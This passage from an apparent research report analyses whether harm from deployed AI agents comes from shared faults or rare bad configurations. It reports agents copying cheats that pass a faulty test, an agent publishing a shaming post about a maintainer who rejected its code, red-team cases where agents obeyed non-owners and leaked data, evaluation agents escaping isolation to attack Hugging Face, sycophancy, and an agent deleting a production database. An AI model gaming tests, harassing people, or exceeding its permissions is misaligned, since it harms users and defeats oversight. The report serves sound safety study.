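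Variety reduced the crowding. Different models agreed with each other less than copies of one model did, though their agreement without any incentive was still 36%. Giving agents personas based on the human participants also reduced crowding. So an operator's text can spread agents out when many answers are equally good, even though it did little to make programming errors differ. The same personas made agents worse at matching when that was the goal.

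Sameness is useful when agents need a common convention or when their shared judgement is correct. It can also help distribute a defence. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that agents adopt and pass on to each other, and found that a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. If a vendor puts such a warning in its default template, every operator who keeps the default gets it, while operators who write their own files have to think of it themselves.

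### Cheating that spreads

A rare agent most clearly matters beyond its own actions when other agents copy it. Vaid tested for such copying in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents (counting an agent again in each round) on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty visible test, which a correct program would fail. Their instructions were not to cheat the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Cheating meant writing code specifically to pass the faulty test.

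Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

The team instructions caused some of the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. An operator might add such a sentence for clarity, but it made agents several times as likely to cheat.

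Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In the record, they could see both the reviewer's opinion of the code and the code itself, which had passed the test. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would do more to prevent copying.

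Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

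The planted agent probably wasn't the only source of the cheating. Of the 191 other agents in each network, 11% is about 21 cheaters, but only six agents could see the planted cheat in the first round, so most of the early cheaters must have found the trick themselves. They may have done so because they saw honest teammates fail. In another of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. On the second problem, all 3,055 submissions obeyed the rule despite the planted cheater. One bad agent therefore had a large effect only where many others were already inclined to follow it.

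Variety in how readily agents copy one another can make a population more fragile. Suppose that one of 100 agents cheats, and each of the others will copy it after seeing a certain number of cheaters. If that number is 10 for everyone, the cheating doesn't spread. If the numbers run from 1 to 99, with one agent at each, the agent who needs one example copies the cheater, the agent who needs two copies them, and eventually all 100 cheat. This happens even though the varied agents need 50 examples on average, compared with 10 in the uniform group. Removing the agent who needs only one example would stop the chain at the start. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978 using the example of a crowd deciding whether to riot.

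An idea can also start spreading from a single agent's configuration. Papadopoulos and colleagues put an idea into one agent's system prompt or SOUL.md, along with text encouraging the agent to spread it. Ideas spread through small coding teams and along chains of up to ten agents, which wrote them into their own files. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The researchers had used several rounds of selection to find the prompts that spread ideas most effectively, so an operator is unlikely to write an equally effective one by accident.

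### Whether mixed populations slow the spread

Vaid's networks all ran on one OpenAI model, so they can't show whether mixing models would have slowed the cheating. In smaller experiments, the models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An agent like that wouldn't pass the cheat on, and its report could warn its neighbours.

A model's developer is again a poor guide to how readily the model copies cheating. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, showed clean coding agents the work of an agent that had learned to cheat during training. The share of submissions that copied its method ranged from about 0% to 85%, depending on the receiving model. In this experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most susceptible and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all.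 Resistance to one cheat may therefore be a poor predictor of resistance to another.

Hu and colleagues also derived a condition for growth, similar to the epidemic threshold for worms. When cheating is still rare, its share of the accepted work grows if

(examples each agent reads × chance of cheating after seeing one cheat among them) / chance of an honest success

is greater than 1. With five examples, a 20% chance of cheating and a 50% chance of honest success, the value is 2, so cheating doubles with each step. If 60% of the agents were equally skilled but never cheated, the average chance of cheating would fall to 8% and the value to 0.8, and the cheating would die out. This extends the formula to a mixed population and assumes that agents pick their examples at random. If they mostly read work from agents like themselves, cheating could still grow within the susceptible group.

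Under the formula, hard tasks are also more dangerous because when few agents succeed honestly, cheating solutions make up more of the examples that others learn from. In experiments, Hu and colleagues found that honest work generally diluted the cheating across the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks the cheating sometimes persisted or grew after the original cheater had left. They also had a clean agent combine one cheater's work with that of three clean agents. The final program almost never cheated if at least one clean agent had passed the tests.

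The evidence on mixing is more indirect for ideas. As the ideas in *Mind Viruses* passed from agent to agent, many lost their original content, partly because they blended with the text already in each agent's SOUL.md. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a more varied population to increase this drift. But an idea could lose its original content and still spread. The chains also didn't test whether varied files would help, because every new agent started with the same default file.

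### Staged groups and independent operators

Simulations and staged teams are good for identifying causes. Vaid could change a single label in the record and count how many more agents cheated, which nobody could do with agents that belong to strangers. The results show that such effects can happen under the conditions tested, but not how often they happen among millions of agents whose operators have never met.

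Vaid's agents shared a task and could read their teammates' code. Most personal agents don't share a record like this, though agents that use the same discussion site or company code repository come close. Real operators also notice odd behaviour, change instructions and switch agents off, which would interrupt some chains of copying. But their agents may run for months and keep what they have copied in memory. A staged experiment could therefore overstate the danger in some cases and understate it in others.

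The markets are simplified in other ways. Ross and colleagues fixed the true value of the stock in advance, and Lee used only the cheapest models with their reasoning set to the minimum. Kohli had to assume what fraction of the market would be managed by agents, which nobody knows yet. The size of the danger depends heavily on that fraction, since the extreme fall grew from 0.6% to 2.2% as the fraction rose from 1% to 15%.

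Varied risk settings, the most effective single form of variety in Kohli's simulation, may also be hard to obtain from millions of independent operators. They protect the market, but each client mainly wants the setting that suits their own portfolio, and many will keep whatever the vendor recommends. A vendor could instead vary its defaults deliberately, at no measurable cost to the average client in the simulation.

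## What incidents with deployed agents show

### One agent's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a 1,100-word blog post that tried to shame him into accepting the change. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

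The AI agent's hit piece on Shambaugh is the clearest known example of harm from one unusual configuration, because the agent's operator later came forward anonymously and released its configuration file, SOUL.md. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the file and finds it surprisingly tame. It describes the agent as "a scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, push back when it is right, and support free speech. It also tells the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information. The file contains no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

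The rest of the configuration probably mattered as much as SOUL.md. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own reminders and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The agent could publish on its blog, and nobody was checking what it wrote. If the operator had required approval for each blog post, they could have stopped this one, whatever SOUL.md contained.

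It is unclear who wrote the most combative lines. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook early on and may have picked up ideas there. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake that a person is more likely to make than a language model is. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some of the file and the agent added to it.

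Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. He found from the account's public activity that it had worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence against a person doing everything by hand, but weaker evidence against a directed attack, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any time and nobody outside has seen those messages.

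The base model is also unknown. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The same files might have led to an attack with any of those models or with only one. An experimenter could find out by running the published file on each candidate model and rejecting that model's code a few hundred times.

The file is tame, which is worrying because many operators could write something similar, but this also suggests that such files seldom lead to an attack. If 1% of 200,000 agents had equally combative files, and each had a 10% chance of publishing an attack in a given month, there would be about 200 attacks a month. Yet Shambaugh knew of no earlier case. Either few agents combine such a file with a blog and public coding work, or the chance per agent is much lower, or most attacks go unnoticed. MJ Rathbun kept submitting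 code for days and attacked nobody else, although by then the operator had told it to be more professional. One incident is not enough to show that this configuration was likely to cause serious harm.

### Six live agents under pressure

Researchers can watch agents more closely when they run the agents themselves. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents their own e-mail accounts, memory and virtual computers, and let them talk to people and each other on Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents normally or tried to break them.

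Agents on both base models, Claude and Kimi, obeyed people who weren't their owners. The two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files for one such researcher. Ash, a Kimi agent, handed over a list of 124 e-mails after another researcher claimed to be in a hurry. Jarvis, also on Kimi, refused to reveal a Social Security number in an e-mail, but revealed it along with a bank account number when asked for the whole message.

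These failures all resulted from how the researchers set up the agents. They deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent, and they placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. Changing an agent's personality would have done little to offset either decision.

In another failure, Quinn, a Kimi agent, repeatedly stopped mid-sentence with an "unknown error" when asked about politically sensitive subjects such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The cut-offs came from the model provider's service, so other agents using that service would probably have had the same problem, however their operators had configured them.

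The two Claude agents also shared a mistake that would not appear in a count of failures. A researcher e-mailed them, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, so they would have trusted the impostor if the story had been true. Each then treated the other's agreement as further support.

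A single agent's configuration could also become a route for attack. Ash agreed to write a "constitution" for the Discord server with a researcher and saved a link to it in memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, later added harmful instructions, such as to persuade other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time but eventually complied in every case after the researcher reworded the instructions. It also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

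The agents resisted some attacks completely. One refused more than 14 variations of an attack that used fake system commands, and the agent Ash refused to forge an email sender's address no matter how the researcher justified the request. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that serious failures could happen, not to estimate how often they do, and they didn't record every failed attempt.

### Failures that reached everybody

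Two earlier failures affected far more people because everyone used the same system. Both involved chatbots, which are simpler than agents, but the companies' accounts show how a fault in a shared layer spreads.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. This is an upper limit on how many people the update reached, and far more than the number it harmed.

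According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combined several changes in one update that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in standard tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy.

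The sycophancy was present throughout the test, and OpenAI missed it because nobody was measuring it, so a larger test group would probably not have helped. A vendor can find a shared fault like this with a small test if it knows what to look for, whereas a sample can miss a rare harmful configuration entirely.

The shared layer also made the fault easier to repair. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm, and started restoring the old model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted around five days. Custom instructions and memory did create some variety among ChatGPT users. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it didn't report in either of its two accounts whether custom instructions gave any protection.

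The second failure came from instructions rather than training. On 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software behind Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a deliberate change over the preceding holiday weekend, when xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

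On either account, a few lines of text changed how Grok behaved for everyone at once. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes a statement made during the episode in which xAI mentioned "millions of users" on X but gave no figure for how many saw the posts. Grok's instructions and MJ Rathbun's were both configurations, and the difference in scale came from how many people used each one.

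Shared faults aren't always repaired faster than individual ones. xAI stopped the Grok failure in under a day, but the GPT-4o problem lasted almost six days, and MJ Rathbun's operator left the agent running for six days after its attack. Most individual faults probably last longer than that, because the case had become famous, which gave the operator an unusual reason to act.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

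In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which METR, an independent AI evaluator, examined the agents' messages and reasoning.

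The agents ran on several models and had many different tasks, so they were not exact copies. But they shared the same infrastructure, and hundreds of them faced impossible tasks at the same time because of a mistake. An impossible task is an extreme version of a hard one, and METR had already found in a June 2026 progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish.

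About 58% of the agents in contact with each other joined the attack. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them joined. This suggests that contact made agents much more likely to join, although agents that were already looking for a way to cheat were more likely to find the others.

One agent had an outsized influence. METR picked 30 agents' records at random and found that nine of the agents had received assignments, directly or through others, from a single organiser. The incident combined a common cause with the influence of one unusual agent. It happened in an evaluation that asked agents to hack, so it is limited evidence about personal assistants. But a company that gives many agents the same tools and a badly designed task could create similar conditions.

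### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news, and gives each incident a number. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 new entries from May to July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 has 108, and the numbering implies 109 from February to April.

Only 11 of the 148 are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least three of these are about criminals using AI, for example to make phishing sites. One is another OpenClaw case, in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the e-mails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, and ignored commands to stop. That incident happened in February, at least two months before its entry.

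The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which searches the news automatically and uses AI to classify what it finds. In early December 2026, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The total includes many hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet.

Of 17 consecutive OECD entries dated 1 and 2 December, nine were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction. The other eight included lawsuits, cyberattacks and fake celebrity photos. None was about an agent that had gone wrong while working for its operator. The OECD also logged a warning about the risks of giving agents access to personal data, although no harm had occurred.

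The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the security company Enkrypt AI, is narrower and closer to what is needed. The company checks each case against its source and records who acted, how, what the agent had access to, whether a safeguard worked and whether anyone suffered real harm. The registry separates researchers' demonstrations from real harm, so most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos* wouldn't count as harm. But its main categories don't include the agent's instructions or memory.

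The counts from these collections can't be added together, because the same event may appear in several of them and some projects reuse others' data. For example, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so its count isn't independent of that database's.

Reported cases of AI misbehaviour in real use may be rising quickly. *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*, an oracore.dev news article about a study of public deployments, reports a fivefold increase in six months. But OpenClaw's growth in its first months suggests that the number of agents may have risen even faster. If the number of agents grew tenfold while incidents grew fivefold, the rate per agent would have halved.

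### Why the counts are not rates

Calculating an incident rate requires the number of incidents and the number of agents that could have had one, and both are uncertain. Counts of installations, accounts and active users differ widely, and an account that looks like an agent's may be run by a person. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

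The number of incidents is probably even less certain. MJ Rathbun's attack became public because it was published on a blog and its target also had one. An operator whose agent sends an embarrassing message or wastes a thousand dollars has little reason to report it. The OECD's monitor depends on journalists, so OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how much coverage each type of harm receives. According to the monitor's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a kind of rate, but it could fall simply because journalists are writing more about AI.

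A rough calculation shows how little the current records can tell us about the rate of serious incidents. It uses three assumptions:

- The MJ Rathbun and Summer Yue cases were the only publicly reported serious incidents with OpenClaw agents in February 2026.
- Between 200,000 and 2.6 million OpenClaw agents were running. The lower figure is the number of verified agents on Moltbook in May, and the higher one is the number that Shapira and colleagues give for registered agents in its first weeks.
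- The share of serious incidents that became public was somewhere between all of them and 1 in 1,000.

| | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that became public | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| Actual incidents | 2 | 2,000 |
| Agents | 2.6 million | 200,000 |
| Incidents per agent in the month | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 100 |

The highest rate is 13,000 times the lowest. Chance adds more uncertainty, because a month with two reported cases is plausible if the long-run monthly average is anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2. Including this uncertainty, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 11 million to 1 in 28.

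The 1 in 10,000 used in the earlier examples is well within this range, but the range also includes values that would make harmful agents extremely rare or commonplace. The calculation also counts incidents, some of which may not have come from harmful configurations. A software fault might have caused the Yue case, and by Shambaugh's odds there is a 25% chance that MJ Rathbun did not act on its own.

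The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. Knowing the exact number of agents would narrow it by a factor of only 13. A vendor could narrow it much more by examining complete logs from a random sample of agents. As with clean tests, a month without serious incidents among 30,000 agents would limit the monthly rate to about 1 in 10,000 agents. Zhang could calculate misbehaviour rates for coding agents because the study covered a known number of sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong.

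Even a reliable incident rate wouldn't show whether configurations caused the incidents. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misunderstood a routine task and caused a 30-hour outage at a rental-management company. The summary names the base model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent software, Cursor, but doesn't include the agent's instructions or the permissions its operator had set. A company that used the same model and software without an outage may have been protected by one setting, or may have been lucky.

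### Bursts and repeat offenders

With better records, researchers could test the two views by looking at when incidents occur and which agents cause them. Suppose a million agents have 520 incidents in a year, an average of 10 a week. The table compares three ways this could happen.

| Cause of the incidents | Variance of the weekly count | Incidents per affected agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents, equally likely for every agent | About 10 | Almost always one |
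| Five independent accidents a week, plus a shared fault that hits 260 agents in one week | About 1,300 | Almost always one |
| 26 bad agents, each with about 20 incidents spread over the year | About 10 | About 20 |

Counts of rare, independent accidents follow a Poisson distribution, so their variance is close to their mean. In the first row, nearly every week would have between 4 and 17 incidents. A common cause produces a burst of incidents, which makes the variance much larger than the mean.

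If a few bad agents fail independently and at a steady rate, they can be detected only by counting incidents per agent. If 520 incidents were spread randomly over a million agents, the chance that any agent had more than one would be only about 13%. Finding even five agents with two incidents each would therefore be strong evidence that some agents are riskier than others.

Researchers would also need to group agents by what they share. If 1% of agents used a certain template but had 30% of the incidents, the template would be a likely cause even if no single agent had failed twice. A burst of incidents alone doesn't show which layer is at fault. The GPT-4o failure came from training and the Grok failure came from instructions, but both affected a huge number of people within days. An outside event, such as a wave of malicious e-mails, could also cause a burst.

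Existing records can be misleading, as applying the test to the AI Incident Database shows. The three quarterly totals of 108, 109 and 148 have a variance 4.3 times their mean. If the incidents were independent and the underlying rate constant, the chance of so much variation would be only about 1.4%, so the totals look like evidence of a burst.

However, at least 15 of the 148 entries are about fake or manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton noticed reports about the country's election, then searched for earlier local cases. Without those 15 entries, the variance is only 1.7 times the mean, which could easily be due to chance. Removing a cluster from one quarter without looking for similar clusters in the others isn't entirely fair, and three totals are very few. But one editor's research created most of the apparent burst. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of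 how often harm occurs.

The databases can also hide real bursts, because they often record an event affecting many people or agents as one incident. Incident 1510, for example, covers the takeover of several high-profile Instagram accounts through one Meta support bot. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or roughly 700. Before METR's investigation, people thought only one or two agents had taken part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Reporting delays can also spread a burst over several months, though researchers could correct for this by using the date each incident happened.

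Agents that cause repeated incidents are just as hard to find. The AI Incident Database's entry for MJ Rathbun, which reproduces Shambaugh's post, has six reports, but they all describe the same attack. Many operators will shut an agent down or change its files after one serious incident, so even a very dangerous configuration may not cause a second. If the operator reuses the files under another name, outsiders would not know to connect the two agents.

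An agent can also fail more often because it had more opportunities to fail. Ash was involved in seven of the eleven main cases in *Agents of Chaos*, but researchers may have tested it more than the other agents, and Shapira and colleagues didn't count the attempts on each one. Three other agents ran on the same base model as Ash, so testing all four an equal number of times could have shown how much of the difference came from Ash's own files and memory.

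Existing databases show that harm from agents comes both from causes shared by many agents and from a few bad configurations, but they can't establish which accounts for most of it. To compare the two, researchers would need to know the date of every incident, which agent was involved, its base model, software version, permissions and add-ons, and what its files contained at the time. They would also need the number of similar agents that had no incident.

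An agent vendor could collect most of this without reading private files. With every incident, it could record a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code computed from the text that is practically always different for different texts. Matching fingerprints would show which agents had identical files. Changing a single word would change the fingerprint, so the vendor would also need a way to recognise near-copies.

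Serious incidents would still need closer investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to read full transcripts, interview staff and rerun the models in similar situations. Rerunning an agent like MJ Rathbun would also require its original files and memory. Only the operator, who may be anonymous, has those.
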